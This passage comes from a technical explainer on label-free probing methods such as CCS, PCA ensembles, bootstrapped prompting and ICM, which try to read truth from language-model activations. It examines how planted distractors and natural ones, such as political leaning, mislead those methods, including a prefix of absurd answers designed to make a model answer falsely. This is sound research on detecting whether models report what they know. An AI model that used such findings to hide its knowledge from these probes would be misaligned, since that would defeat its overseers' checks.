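A change of orientation is less likely to explain the CommonClaim result. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained supervised probes on four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights, presenting some statements alone and others after a question such as "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the truth directions with and without a question were almost at right angles, but differently worded questions gave closely aligned directions. All three CommonClaim wordings ask whether an answer is true, so the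 truth direction may have stayed roughly in place while its strength changed. The comparison is loose because the paper did not test long instructions like the professor's.

### Or did the model work out better answers?

Alternatively, the instructions may improve the model's judgement, and the probes may do better because there is more truth to detect. CCS requires the model to evaluate each answer while reading it, and a warning about myths might encourage this.

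Poulis and colleagues found some evidence that a prompt can have this kind of effect. Their probes trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the statements stood alone, but the same kind of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when a question came first. Asking for a judgement seems to make a model represent correctness more uniformly across subjects. In the CommonClaim test, though, even the default wording asked for a judgement.

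The Mistral-7B figures count against the rival interpretation. If the prompts had improved the answers inside the model, the supervised ceiling should have risen, but it did not move. The model's own answers became slightly less accurate with the literal instructions and seven points less accurate with the professor prompt. Other models showed no consistent benefit either. Llama-3-8B's accuracy went from 69% to 64% with the literal instructions and to 72% with the professor prompt. Phi-2's went from 54% to 59% with the literal instructions and was 54% with the professor prompt.

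This evidence is not decisive. A supervised probe can use anything that correlates with the labels, so it might reach 81% partly through features other than the model's judgement, and could then miss an improvement in that judgement. A model's answers can also be worse than the information in its activations, which is why CCS was invented.

It is less clear whether truth became easier to read in Chinchilla. Farquhar and colleagues measured the supervised ceiling on the training examples, so the ceiling cannot show whether it did. Lin, Hilton and Evans had also found that the same instructions improved models' answers on TruthfulQA.

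Laurito and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the prompt leads the model to simulate someone more knowledgeable. Their results show that a named expert is not required, because PCA gained as much from the literal instructions as from Professor Smith, although CCS gained three points more with the professor. The model might still infer a careful writer from the instructions alone.

If the instructions produce better answers, the default probes may have captured the model's judgement accurately, and the remedy is to word the question better. If the instructions only make existing information more prominent, the default probes missed that information.

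### A misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite result. They put seven questions with absurd answers before each prompt. In these answers, Abraham Lincoln was president of the United States in 1955, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and the square root of banana is 42. They intended this prefix to make a model imitate the pattern and answer the real question wrongly, even if its activations still held the right answer.

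UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, was the only model whose own answers became clearly less accurate with the prefix. The table gives its average accuracy over all datasets and prompts.

| Method on UnifiedQA | Without prefix | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CCS, encoder activations | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| PCA on pair differences | 78.8% | 76.7% |
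| Logistic regression (ceiling) | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| CCS, decoder activations | 81.0% | 73.5% |

The headline result is in the second row, where CCS stayed accurate despite the prefix while the model's answers became 9.5 points worse. The researchers applied these probes to the encoder. When they applied CCS to the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell almost as much as the answers' accuracy did.

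The prefix had little effect in the other models, and it did not always favour CCS. In DeBERTa, CCS's accuracy fell by 3.1 points, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell by 0.8. GPT-J's answers became 3.2 points more accurate.

It is also unclear whether the false answers caused the drop in UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, and suggest that either prefix may be unlike the text the model was trained on. On film reviews, many of the words that UnifiedQA gave the highest probability after the misleading prefix were numbers, which have nothing to do with sentiment, so the prefix may have made the model worse at producing the right kind of answer. The test is therefore better evidence that CCS can work when a model's outputs are unhelpful than that it can find the truth when a model lies.

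The two findings are compatible because a prompt can affect a model's answers differently from how prominently it represents truth. The prefix made UnifiedQA's answers worse but apparently left truth prominent in the encoder. The instructions made truth easier for label-free probes to find in Mistral-7B but did not improve its answers.

The choice of questions probably matters too. Suppose truth has a strength of 3 in the toy model and its strongest competitor has a strength of 1. If a prompt weakens truth to 2, PCA still picks out truth. If the two were nearly tied, losing a third of its strength would put truth behind, and PCA would pick out the competitor instead. Burns and colleagues averaged over ten datasets, including easy ones such as film reviews, where truth may have been much stronger than its competitors. The gap could easily be smaller for questions about misconceptions, because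 a false answer that many people believe resembles a true one in many respects.

Other irrelevant text affects CCS. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, placed a premise before each statement in tests on Llama-2 and OLMo models, then replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters. Neither replacement should change whether the statement is true, but both often changed the output of the probes, supervised ones as well as CCS. The probes were already trained, so irrelevant text can change a trained probe's output as well as influence which feature a probe learns during training.

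### One template or several

Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all their wordings together, and its accuracy varied less across them than the accuracy of the models' own answers did. This result doesn't show how much the probe would change if a user trained it on only one wording, as in the TruthfulQA and CommonClaim tests.

Farquhar and colleagues compared training on a single standard template with training on several, and saw no major effect:

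- On BoolQ, a single template was slightly worse for Chinchilla and T5-11B and made no difference for T5-FLAN-XXL.
- On IMDb, a single template was slightly better for Chinchilla, with less variation between seeds.
- On DBpedia, a single template was slightly better for T5-11B.
- The remaining combinations gave roughly the same results either way.

This makes it unlikely that their other results depended on using only one template. Wording may still matter, because they did not include TruthfulQA in the comparison, and ordinary templates may differ less from each other than a prompt with no instructions differs from one with a paragraph of them.

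Pooling the wordings also doesn't guarantee a better probe. Suppose that under one wording the pair differences have a variance of 36 along the direction of a competing feature and 4 along the truth direction, and that under another wording these variances are 4 and 16. Normalising each wording separately, as Burns and colleagues did, removes the average difference between the wordings but not these variances. If the directions are the same under both wordings, the pooled variances are 20 for the competing feature and 10 for truth. PCA on the pooled data therefore picks the competing feature, although PCA on the second wording alone would have picked truth.

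### Choosing without labels

Farquhar and colleagues found that a non-default wording worked best, but they could identify it only because they had the correct answers. Someone using CCS for its intended purpose would not have those answers, and the other available signals are poor substitutes.

The CCS loss can't settle the choice, because a distractor can have as low a loss as truth. A user could also check, without labels, whether probes from different seeds agree, and in the CommonClaim test the accuracy of CCS probes was slightly more spread out under the default wording. But seeds can agree on the wrong feature, as they did about Alice's stated opinion.

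Choosing the wording under which the model answers best requires labels, and for Mistral-7B it would have selected the default, which was the worst of the three for the probes. Common sense may not be enough to choose a warning on an unfamiliar subject, because the user may not know which mistakes to warn against. Lin, Hilton and Evans knew that their test was full of myths when they wrote their warning against them. Naming the wanted feature in the prompt is also unreliable, because Canavan and colleagues found that most methods still follow the most salient feature.

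Published accuracies may not show how much these choices matter. Wen and colleagues, who developed the label-free method that uses a model's own predictions, reported 63% accuracy for CCS on TruthfulQA as a comparison. They had used the correct answers to choose both the best layer and which side of the probe counted as true. A user without labels could not make either choice that way, and would also have to choose the wording without being able to check which worked best.

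A small set of questions with known answers would help with all three choices. But researchers want label-free methods for questions people can't check, and a wording that works on questions they can check may not be the best one for those.

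## Repeating the experiments on six newer models, and a partial repair

The results on stray words and on Alice came mainly from three models from 2022 or earlier, and Google DeepMind never released the largest of them, Chinchilla. Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on six models that anyone can download: Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Phi-2, Phi-3 and Pythia-6.9B. Stray words misled the probes as badly as before. Alice's stated opinion misled them less than before, and her anti-capitalism did not seem to mislead them at all. As a repair, the researchers proposed normalising the activations differently. This recovered much of the lost accuracy in their own tests but did not help in an independent trial.

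### Stray words again

The main results come from Mistral-7B at layer 24, three quarters of the way through the network. For the random-word and stated-opinion tests, the researchers also read activations a quarter and halfway through the network and at the last layer, and did the same for the other five models. They fitted each probe 50 times. All six models have fewer than nine billion weights, compared with Chinchilla's 70 billion, so size could explain any difference from the original results.

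The new experiments used pairs of words from a standard word list instead of "Banana" and "Shed". On Mistral-7B, the accuracy of CCS and PCA on the sentiment of film reviews fell almost to chance, although a supervised probe could still recover the sentiment. All the CCS probes were near chance on sentiment and agreed closely with the stray word, whereas in Chinchilla only some CCS seeds had found the word. The other models and layers gave comparable results, so the effect doesn't depend on one model or on that pair of words.

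### Missing the truth without following Alice

The test with Alice's stated opinion used the original prompt. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% accuracy on sentiment and PCA averaged 68%, while the supervised ceiling was 85%. Only a few of the CCS probes followed Alice's opinion, even though most were at chance on sentiment. This differs from the Chinchilla result, where the CCS figure looked similar but the probes had adopted her opinion.

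One can only see this by measuring both accuracies. Let a be a probe's accuracy on sentiment, b its agreement with Alice, and q its accuracy on the reviews that Alice gets right. Alice is right about half the reviews. On those, the probe agrees with both her and the truth or with neither. On the other half, it agrees with exactly one of them. Adding these up gives

a + b = q + ½

The table shows what this means for four kinds of probe.

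| What the probe follows | Accuracy on sentiment | Agreement with Alice | Accuracy where Alice is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Alice | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Both, siding with each equally often when they disagree | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A probe that scores 50% on both measures does no better than guessing even when Alice and the review agree, so it can't be tracking a mix of the two. Most of the CCS probes on Mistral-7B seem to have been close to this. The longer prompt stopped them from tracking the sentiment, but what they tracked instead is unknown. In the other models, Alice's opinion often did pull the probes away from the sentiment, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

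A model that always copied Alice would be right half the time. Phi-3's own answers were right 93% of the time without her opinion and 92% with it, so it hardly copied her, despite being told that everyone does. Mistral-7B fell from 68% to 59%, Llama-3-8B went from 59% to 60%, and Phi-2 rose from 54% to 68%. Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B were at chance either way. If the Chinchilla probes were tracking the word the model expected next, as Varma suggested, Alice should have less influence on the probes of models that don't expect her word. Comparing how closely each model's answers and probes follow her would test this.

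### The anti-capitalist loses her influence

In the original company experiment, almost half of the CCS seeds on Chinchilla produced probes that matched anti-capitalist Alice's wrong answers about companies. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this on any of the three models they tried. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate on company texts, and a few were near chance. None was near 0%, the accuracy expected of a probe that matched Alice's answers. PCA was 100% accurate on company texts and on other topics.

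A probe that tracks Alice's opinion would score 0% on company texts, but it would score 100% if the researchers oriented it by picking the side that did better on those texts alone. Their plots make this an unlikely explanation for PCA's results. With the anti-capitalist prompt, the direction of greatest variation separated the texts fairly cleanly by which choice was correct, not by which choice Alice would make.

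The same prompt had a large effect on what the models answered when asked directly:

| Model | Companies, default | Companies, anti-capitalist | Other topics, default | Other topics, anti-capitalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% | 98% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% | 98% | 53% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% | 94% | 90% |

None of the models applied Alice's rule exactly, which would have given 0% accuracy on companies and 100% on everything else. Llama-3-8B gave her wrong answer for 83% of the company texts but was close to guessing on other topics. Mistral-7B agreed with her only slightly more than 60% of the time, both on companies and on other topics.

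On company texts, PCA on Mistral-7B's activations was right every time, while the model's own answers were right 39% of the time. This is a good result for label-free probes, but the task was easy and the correct topic was evidently prominent.

The researchers think model size is the most likely reason the results differ from Chinchilla's. A model as small as Mistral-7B may not represent Alice's opinion prominently enough for a probe to find it. The original results on T5-FLAN-XXL, an 11-billion-weight model that also kept to the correct topic, are consistent with this. But the smaller models did pick up something of Alice's rule, since it changed their answers. They may work out her answer only in later layers, or represent it more faintly than the correct topic. If size is the reason, the problem would get worse in larger models, where people most want to use such probes. A test on a large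 open model would be more informative than further tests on small ones.

### Normalising within clusters

The repair, cluster normalisation, changes only the step before the probe's training:

1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of the two halves.
2. Sort these averages into clusters. The researchers used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points and, unlike k-means, does not need to be told how many there are. They set the minimum cluster size to five.
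3. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the "positive" halves from each "positive" half and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" halves.
4. Train CCS or PCA as usual on all the pairs together.

The toy model from the section on prominence shows why this can remove a stray word without removing the sentiment. There, the activations for a text were

φ = A·t·e₁ + B·w·e₂ + C·tw·e₃ + D·ts·e₄

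where t is the answer word, w the added word and s the sentiment of the review, each coded as +1 or −1. The two halves of a pair have opposite values of t, so every term that contains t cancels when they are averaged:

½[φ(x⁺) + φ(x⁻)] = B·w·e₂

The averages fall into two clusters, one for "Shed" and one for "Banana". In the "Shed" cluster, where w = +1, a "positive" half is A·e₁ + B·e₂ + C·e₃ + D·s·e₄. If good and bad reviews are equally common in the cluster, the average of these halves is A·e₁ + B·e₂ + C·e₃, and subtracting it leaves D·s·e₄. Subtracting the average of the "negative" halves likewise leaves −D·s·e₄. The "Banana" cluster has different averages but the same remainders, so the pair difference is 2D·s·e₄ in both clusters.

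With C = 3 and D = 1, the differences along e₃ and e₄ change as follows (leaving out the rescaling):

| Review | Added word | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Shed | (6, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Good | Banana | (−6, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Bad | Shed | (6, −2) | (0, −2) |
| Bad | Banana | (−6, −2) | (0, −2) |

PCA would have sorted the reviews by word before and now sorts them by sentiment. Ordinary normalisation can't do this because it subtracts one average for both words. The two words' effects cancel out in that average, so subtracting it doesn't remove them.

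### How much accuracy came back

These are the results on Mistral-7B. The last column gives the gain as a share of the gap between the original accuracy and the supervised ceiling.

| Test | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Ceiling | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% | 59% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% | 70% |
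| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% | 72% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% | 6% |

Laurito and colleagues used cluster normalisation only for training. They normalised the test data in the ordinary way, over the whole test set, because they wanted probes that would also work on new texts, which might not belong to any of the training clusters. This made the test stricter, since the stray word was still in the data when they measured accuracy.

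In the toy model, the test differences are again (±6, ±2). The 6 has no effect on a probe that points exactly along e₄. But a probe with weight 1 on e₄ and weight k on e₃ gives a pair the score 2s + 6kw, so the word determines the sign of the score once k is larger than a third. CCS training cannot correct this tilt, because the training data no longer vary along e₃ and the probe keeps its initial weight there. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from the test conditions and not from faulty clusters.

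The gap may also come from features that combine the distractor with truth, which the researchers note the method does not remove. Suppose the activations also contain a term G·tsw·e₅. It contains t, so it cancels in the pair averages. It also averages to zero within a balanced cluster, so centring does not remove it, and it adds 2G·sw·e₅ to the pair difference. If G is larger than D, PCA picks e₅, and the resulting probe classifies every review that ends in "Shed" correctly and every review that ends in "Banana" incorrectly.

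The opinion results are harder to explain. The researchers attribute the gain for CCS to the removal of Alice's opinion, but they also report that only a few CCS probes had followed her. Removing her opinion should therefore have helped only those few, and it is not clear why the average rose by 21 points while PCA gained only one. The clusters may have captured something else, such as the length of the review, or the rescaling within clusters may have made the sentiment more prominent. Cluster normalisation also tended to help a little on the default prompts, which had no planted distractor. Repeating the test with random clusters of the same sizes would show whether the clusters need to match Alice's opinion.

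Averaged over the six models, cluster normalisation usually helped with random words at every layer tested. The gains were smaller with Alice's opinion, though CCS did consistently better at three of the four layers. The exception was Phi-2, whose probes did worse with cluster normalisation in the opinion test. The researchers suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable, but this doesn't fit their other figures very well. When asked directly about the reviews with the default prompts, Phi-2 did at least as well as Gemma-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and on the random-word version it was right 84% of the time, compared with 51% for each of the other two.

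### What the pair averages must and must not contain

Cluster normalisation works only if the distractor is visible in the pair averages. In the toy model, the harm a distractor does depends on C, the strength of its combination with the answer, but the clustering depends on B, the strength of the distractor by itself. A stray word is an ideal case because the probe reads the activations at that very word, which should make B very large. A distractor with a large C and a small B would mislead the probe without forming clear clusters. A feature that varies by degrees, such as how familiar a claim sounds, might do the same because its values may not form separate dense groups.

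The averages must also carry no information about truth. Laurito and colleagues list this as a limitation, adding that the condition seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation. Whether the answer fits the review, ts, does cancel in the average. Whether the review is good, s, does not, because it is the same in both halves. The toy model left out a separate term for s. With such a term, E·s·e₆, the average becomes

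B·w·e₂ + E·s·e₆

If E is large, the algorithm may put good and bad reviews in separate clusters. Centring a cluster of good reviews would then remove the whole truth signal, just as ordinary normalisation does when every review in the dataset is good. A language model that reads a film review presumably represents its sentiment before any answer appears, so the gains in the random-word test suggest that sentiment was too weak to dominate the clustering there. The same may not be true of other questions.

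Centring a mixed cluster does less damage. If 90% of its reviews are good, centring turns a truth signal of +1 and −1 into +0.2 and −1.8. The signs are still right, but the good reviews are now close to the boundary. Very small clusters are riskier, because a cluster of five can't be evenly balanced, and if good and bad reviews are equally common, there is a one in 16 chance that all five have the same sentiment. This arithmetic may overstate the danger, though, since Canavan and colleagues found that probes trained only on incorrect maths solutions still worked.

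Laurito and colleagues say in their abstract that the method does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it attributes to a simulated agent. The pair averages may explain why. The answer a certain group of people would give to a question is, like the correct answer, a property of the question and is the same in both halves of the pair. There is no general reason for the group's answer to affect the clusters if the correct answer does not, so the method has no principled way to remove what people believe and keep what is true. Alice's stated opinion is easier to remove because the prompt states it in one of two words. In the CommonClaim test, which had no planted distractor, the method made practically no difference.

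### An independent trial

Canavan and colleagues tried cluster normalisation on Llama 3.1 8B with school maths problems. Each prompt contained two proposed solutions and a professor's numerical answer, which matched one of the two at random. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve accuracy for either CCS or PCA. They did not run it on all their other datasets, so this negative result covers only one model and one type of question.

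This case is still informative because the professor's opinion resembles Alice's but takes a different form. Alice says "positive" or "negative", so the film-review prompts fall naturally into two groups. The professor's number changes from problem to problem, and the relevant feature is which solution it matches. The pair averages may well vary more with the problem's content than with that match, in which case the algorithm would form the wrong clusters or none. This explanation is a guess, but anyone with the activations could check it by seeing which prompts the algorithm grouped together.

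Another useful test would be a distractor that nobody planted, such as the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant options that Schouten and Bloem found in COPA. They describe cluster normalisation as an attempt to eliminate less relevant directions, whereas their own method tries to find all of them. They did not compare the two methods on this dataset. Pleasantness is a matter of degree, so it might not form clusters.

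At least one of the developers of cluster normalisation has since worked without it. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PCA on pair differences with ordinary centring to judge which of two texts was better or which continuation made more sense. They argue that the model's judgement will in most cases be the most salient difference left after centring. Across six datasets and four families of models, with up to 123 billion weights, the label-free probes agreed with human labels more often than the models' direct answers did, except on the smallest model. On a separate test set that included adversarial examples, probes on Llama 3.1 70B lost accuracy, but less than the model's own answers did. The comparison did not include cluster normalisation, so whether it would have helped is unknown,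 but the results suggest that ordinary centring is often good enough when the prompt asks for a comparison and contains no planted opinion.

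## Competing features in maths solutions, political statements and online comments

Researchers had added the stray words and Alice's opinions to the text, and the methods these features misled were all probes. Canavan and colleagues looked for the same failure in more realistic tasks and in methods that don't use a probe. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, political statements and comments from a news site. On all three, most methods often followed another feature instead of the right answer. This happened even when the researchers asked the model directly, or trained a probe with correct labels on an easier task.

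### What they compared

The researchers used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which has had no further training to follow instructions. They imagine a user who has unlabelled examples of a hard task and labelled examples of a much easier one, but doesn't know which features of the hard examples might compete with the right answer.

| Method | Learns from | How it works |
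|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | Nothing | Compares the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False" |
| Bootstrapped few-shot prompting | The model's own answers | Puts earlier answers into the prompt as worked examples, then asks again |
| CCS, and PCA on pair differences | Unlabelled hard examples | Train a probe on contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger | Trains a supervised probe and applies it to the hard task |
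| Mixture | Both kinds of example | Adds the CCS loss on hard examples to a supervised loss on easy ones |
| Ensemble | Hard examples, sometimes with the easy labels | Combines 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions |

The prompts for these tasks state a claim and end with "I think this claim is". The probes use contrast pairs, in which one copy of the prompt ends with "True" added and the other with "False".

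The researchers read activations at the layer where CCS did best on unmodified maths problems. They used labels to choose that layer and to orient the label-free probes. Both uses of labels favour the probes, so the probes' failures are stronger evidence against them.

### A professor, exclamation marks and a change of tense

GSM8K is the collection of school maths problems on which cluster normalisation had not helped. Each prompt contained one right and one wrong solution, and the claim that Response 1 was more correct than Response 2. The researchers picked one solution at random and gave it an extra feature.

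| Added feature | What changed | Fall in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt's writer is unsure, but reports a professor's answer, which matches the chosen solution | More than 10 points |
| Punctuation | The chosen solution has extra full stops, exclamation marks and question marks | At most 5 points |
| Tense | The chosen solution is in the past or future tense | At most 2 points |

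The first feature is related to Alice's stated opinion. All three features, like her opinion, form an XOR with the answer word, so normalisation does not remove them.

A fall of 10 points can mean that the added feature decided a large share of the answers. Suppose a method has accuracy p on the original problems, and the new feature takes over on a share f of them, chosen without regard to which solution is right. On that share the method is right half the time, so its accuracy falls by

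f · (p − ½)

The table shows the share f for three starting accuracies.

| Original accuracy | Fall of 10 points | Fall of 5 points | Fall of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 17% | 7% |
| 70% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 60% | 100% | 50% | 20% |

By the same formula, a method that started at 60% and lost 10 points would be following the professor on every problem. A small fall therefore isn't always reassuring, because a method that was barely better than chance has little accuracy to lose.

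Trusting a professor is sensible if you can't solve a problem yourself, and this professor is unreliable only because the researchers chose the answer at random. The professor's answer may therefore change Llama's judgement of which solution is right. A method that reported this judgement faithfully would then lose accuracy, even if it hadn't mistakenly picked up whether a solution matches the professor's number. Exclamation marks are not evidence about arithmetic, which may partly explain why they did less harm. Replacing the professor with a dice roll would separate the two effects, because it would keep the matching number but remove the reason to believe it.

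### Political leaning instead of factual correctness

LIAR is a dataset of statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each has a label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Political stance is a distractor that occurs naturally in these statements.

The researchers used two prompts for the same statements. One claimed that the statement was politically left-wing, and the other claimed that it was factually correct. With the first prompt, every method's answers matched political stance better than correctness, as they should. With the second, the answers from every method except ensembles of PCA directions still matched political stance better.

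The success with the first prompt is therefore weak evidence that the methods responded to the question, because a method that always sorted statements by leaning would also do very well on that prompt and fail on the other.

A lack of factual knowledge can't by itself explain why the answers consistently match political stance, because random guesses would match it only half the time. Checking a politician's claim about unemployment, for example, requires outside knowledge that a small model may lack, and this would make it easier for stance to determine the answer. In the toy model, weak information about the facts means a small D, so even a modest C is enough to decide the answer.

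It is also possible that Llama did answer the question, but with a political bias. If it tends to judge left-wing statements correct, its answers will follow political leaning even when it is evaluating correctness. Something similar happened in another of the paper's tests, on the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Canavan and colleagues used political opinions with no objectively right answer, and bootstrapped prompting classified all the liberal ones as correct.

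If the methods did not take the question into account, a better way of selecting the feature might help. But a method could find the model's representation of correctness perfectly and still give biased answers if that representation is itself mixed up with politics. This resembles the worry behind the Alice experiments, because "correct according to a liberal writer" is a character's view, though here no character appears in the prompt.

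### Toxicity and sexual explicitness

Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled for several kinds of incivility. The researchers paired these features in various ways, with one as the target and the other as the competitor. Their main example is sexual explicitness against toxicity.

When the claim was "This comment is toxic", the methods did well. When it was "This comment is sexually explicit", the answers from every method tested except bootstrapped prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. This is a weaker result than the one on LIAR, because a method that matched both features equally still matched the right one. The two features are also related, since people may find a comment toxic because it is explicit.

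Here the methods detect a different property of the comment from the intended one, rather than confusing true statements with false ones in general. Someone looking at a list of comments sorted by toxicity might not notice the difference, because many of the comments marked "explicit" would be offensive in some way.

### Why the problem isn't confined to CCS

CCS and PCA have their own weaknesses, such as a normalisation step that fails to remove any XOR with the answer word. Zero-shot prompting uses the model's next-word prediction, without contrast pairs, normalisation or a probe. If it follows the same distractors, the problem can't lie only in how CCS trains its probe.

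The result for easy-to-hard probes is more surprising, because they learn from correct labels. The labelled statements compare numbers, so political leaning can't explain the labels and the probe has no reason to learn it. But the probe has no reason to avoid it either. Suppose training produces a weight of 1 along the truth direction e₄ and, by accident, a small weight k along the direction e₃ that represents leaning. Number comparisons don't vary along e₃, so this accident costs nothing in training. On a political statement, the score for a pair is

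2D·s + 2kC·w

with s now standing for correctness and w for leaning. If the model represents leaning strongly and correctness faintly, say C = 6 and D = 1, then a k of 0.2 is enough for leaning to decide the answer.

This explanation is based on the toy model, and the experiment didn't measure it directly. In preliminary tests on the maths problems, the researchers added more easy datasets and got similar results. Comparing numbers is also very different from checking political claims, so the experiment shows only that correct labels on a narrow, distant task are not enough. Supervision might still work when the easy task is close to the hard one.

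Canavan and colleagues tested all these methods against competing features on only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It is a pretrained model, and such models are known for continuing text rather than answering the question they were given. T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, was less affected by distractions than the T5 model it came from. Repeating the LIAR test on a chat model would show how much of the failure comes from using a model without instruction tuning.

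### Was the winning feature really the most salient?

Canavan and colleagues suggest that salience explains all three results. In their account, the professor's agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, political leaning is more salient than correctness, and toxicity is more salient than explicitness. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not measure salience separately but inferred it from which feature the probe recovered.

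The explanation is close to circular when used this way, because if the probe had picked out correctness on LIAR, one would have concluded that correctness was more salient. The same problem applies to a fourth dataset, of safe or malicious computer commands. In a summary of the work, Canavan and colleagues attribute low accuracy on this dataset partly to salient features such as the length of the answer.

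The hypothesis has some content, because the same feature tended to win across very different methods. This suggests that which feature wins depends on the model and the data rather than on any one method. We would also see this pattern if some features were easier to work out than others. You can often tell a statement's political leaning from its vocabulary, but judging whether it is correct requires facts outside the text. Similarly, finding which solution ends in the professor's number takes less work than checking two solutions.

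A simple independent test for probes would use labels for both features to find a direction for each, then measure how much the pair differences vary along each direction before running any label-free method. If the differences on LIAR varied more along the direction for political leaning than along the one for correctness, PCA's failure would be expected. One could then check whether the same measurement predicts which feature a label-free method finds on new datasets. To separate salience from ignorance, one could restrict the test to statements that a supervised probe classifies correctly and with confidence. If PCA still found leaning instead of correctness on those statements, the model's lack of knowledge would not explain the failure.

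It is less clear what to measure for prompting, which doesn't depend directly on variance. "Salience" may mean large variance for PCA, overlap with the learned direction for the easy-to-hard probe, and influence on the next word for prompting. These properties may well occur together, but that isn't guaranteed.

### Bootstrapping

Bootstrapped prompting is the simplest of the possible remedies. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), describes how it works:

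1. Ask the model about each example without any worked examples.
2. Put eight of these answers into a prompt as if they were correct labels, and ask again.
3. Put the new answers into a longer prompt, with up to 128 examples, and ask once more.

This can work very well on ordinary tasks. Llama 3.1 8B reached about 61% on GSM8K solutions with randomly labelled examples in the prompt, compared with about 68% with correctly labelled examples, and two rounds of bootstrapping recovered much of the difference. When the task was to guess which blog post a man wrote, one round was enough to match the performance with correct labels.

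Shrivastava and colleagues stress that these tests were idealised, with balanced data and no feature more salient than the right answer. They warn that the technique might fail where a salient human belief is wrong. The procedure reuses the model's answers as worked examples, so repetition reinforces whichever feature those answers match best. Suppose the first answers on LIAR match political leaning 65% of the time and correctness 55% of the time. The worked examples then illustrate leaning better than correctness, and the model may pick up that pattern in the next round.

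This might also explain why the technique worked on Civil Comments. If the first answers there matched explicitness slightly better than toxicity, later rounds would have widened the gap. On LIAR, bootstrapping still followed political leaning.

### Ensembles and mixtures

Truth may be among the features a label-free method can find, even if it isn't the first. The researchers therefore combined many probes into an ensemble and tried two ways of weighting them.

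One method weights the probes by consensus. Each new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. The toy model gives little reason to expect this to favour truth. If pair differences are ±6 for the distractor and ±2 for truth, and each probe has random weights r₃ and r₄ on these two directions, a probe sorts by the distractor whenever 6|r₃| is larger than 2|r₄|. This happens for about 80% of random probes. The vote gives the distractor components of those probes the same sign, so they add up, while their truth components have random signs and mostly cancel.

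The other way uses labels from the easy task. Each probe's weight is proportional to

exp(AUROC / 0.1)

where the AUROC measures how well the probe ranks the number comparisons. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5. If there is one such direction among 128 and the others are all at 0.5, it receives 30% of the total weight and each of the others about half a percent. In this example truth would easily outweigh a distractor three times as strong, provided the same direction represents truth in both tasks.

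In the experiments, only ensembles of PCA directions gave answers on LIAR that followed factual correctness more than political leaning, but they failed on Civil Comments. The researchers also rescaled the probes so that none would dominate because of its variance. This should help in the toy model, but it reduced accuracy on the maths problems with a professor. Most of the 128 directions probably carry little useful information, and rescaling gives them as much influence as the few that do.

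The toy model shows how mixing CCS with easy labels can fail. The supervised loss trains the probe to detect truth in number comparisons, while the CCS loss rewards confident, opposite outputs on political statements. A probe with weight on both e₃ and e₄ can satisfy both losses by detecting truth where only truth varies and political leaning where that feature is strong. The easy labels would rule out political leaning only if the easy examples also contained it and it didn't match their labels. On LIAR and Civil Comments, the mixture was not among the exceptions.

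The two successes came from different methods, bootstrapping on Civil Comments and PCA ensembles on LIAR. Since the researchers tried about ten methods, one success on each dataset may partly be luck. A user without labels would not know which method to trust.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the label-free method of Wen and colleagues, tries to solve the problem with a different objective. It assigns "True" or "False" to every example in a dataset and searches for the set of labels with the highest score

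α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

P is the probability that the model assigns to label yᵢ for example xᵢ, given the other examples and their labels. The sum is high when the labels are mutually predictable, meaning that the model can predict each one from the rest. The other term counts violations of simple rules, such as labelling two different answers to the same maths problem as true. The constant α, usually 50 at the start, sets the balance between the two terms. The search begins with about eight random labels and adds or corrects one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

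ICM did much better than CCS on standard tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 77% on GSM8K solutions, compared with 67% for CCS and 78% for training on correct labels. Wen and colleagues accept Farquhar and colleagues' argument that many features satisfy logical consistency, and say that mutual predictability addresses this problem.

It does so in part. The zero-loss theorem covers every sorting of the questions, including arbitrary ones. A model can't predict arbitrary labels from one another, though it can predict labels that follow political leaning. The table gives the sum in the formula for 100 examples, with invented probabilities.

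| What the labels follow | Probability of each label | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.5 | −69 |
| Truth, on which the model is often unsure | 0.8 | −22 |
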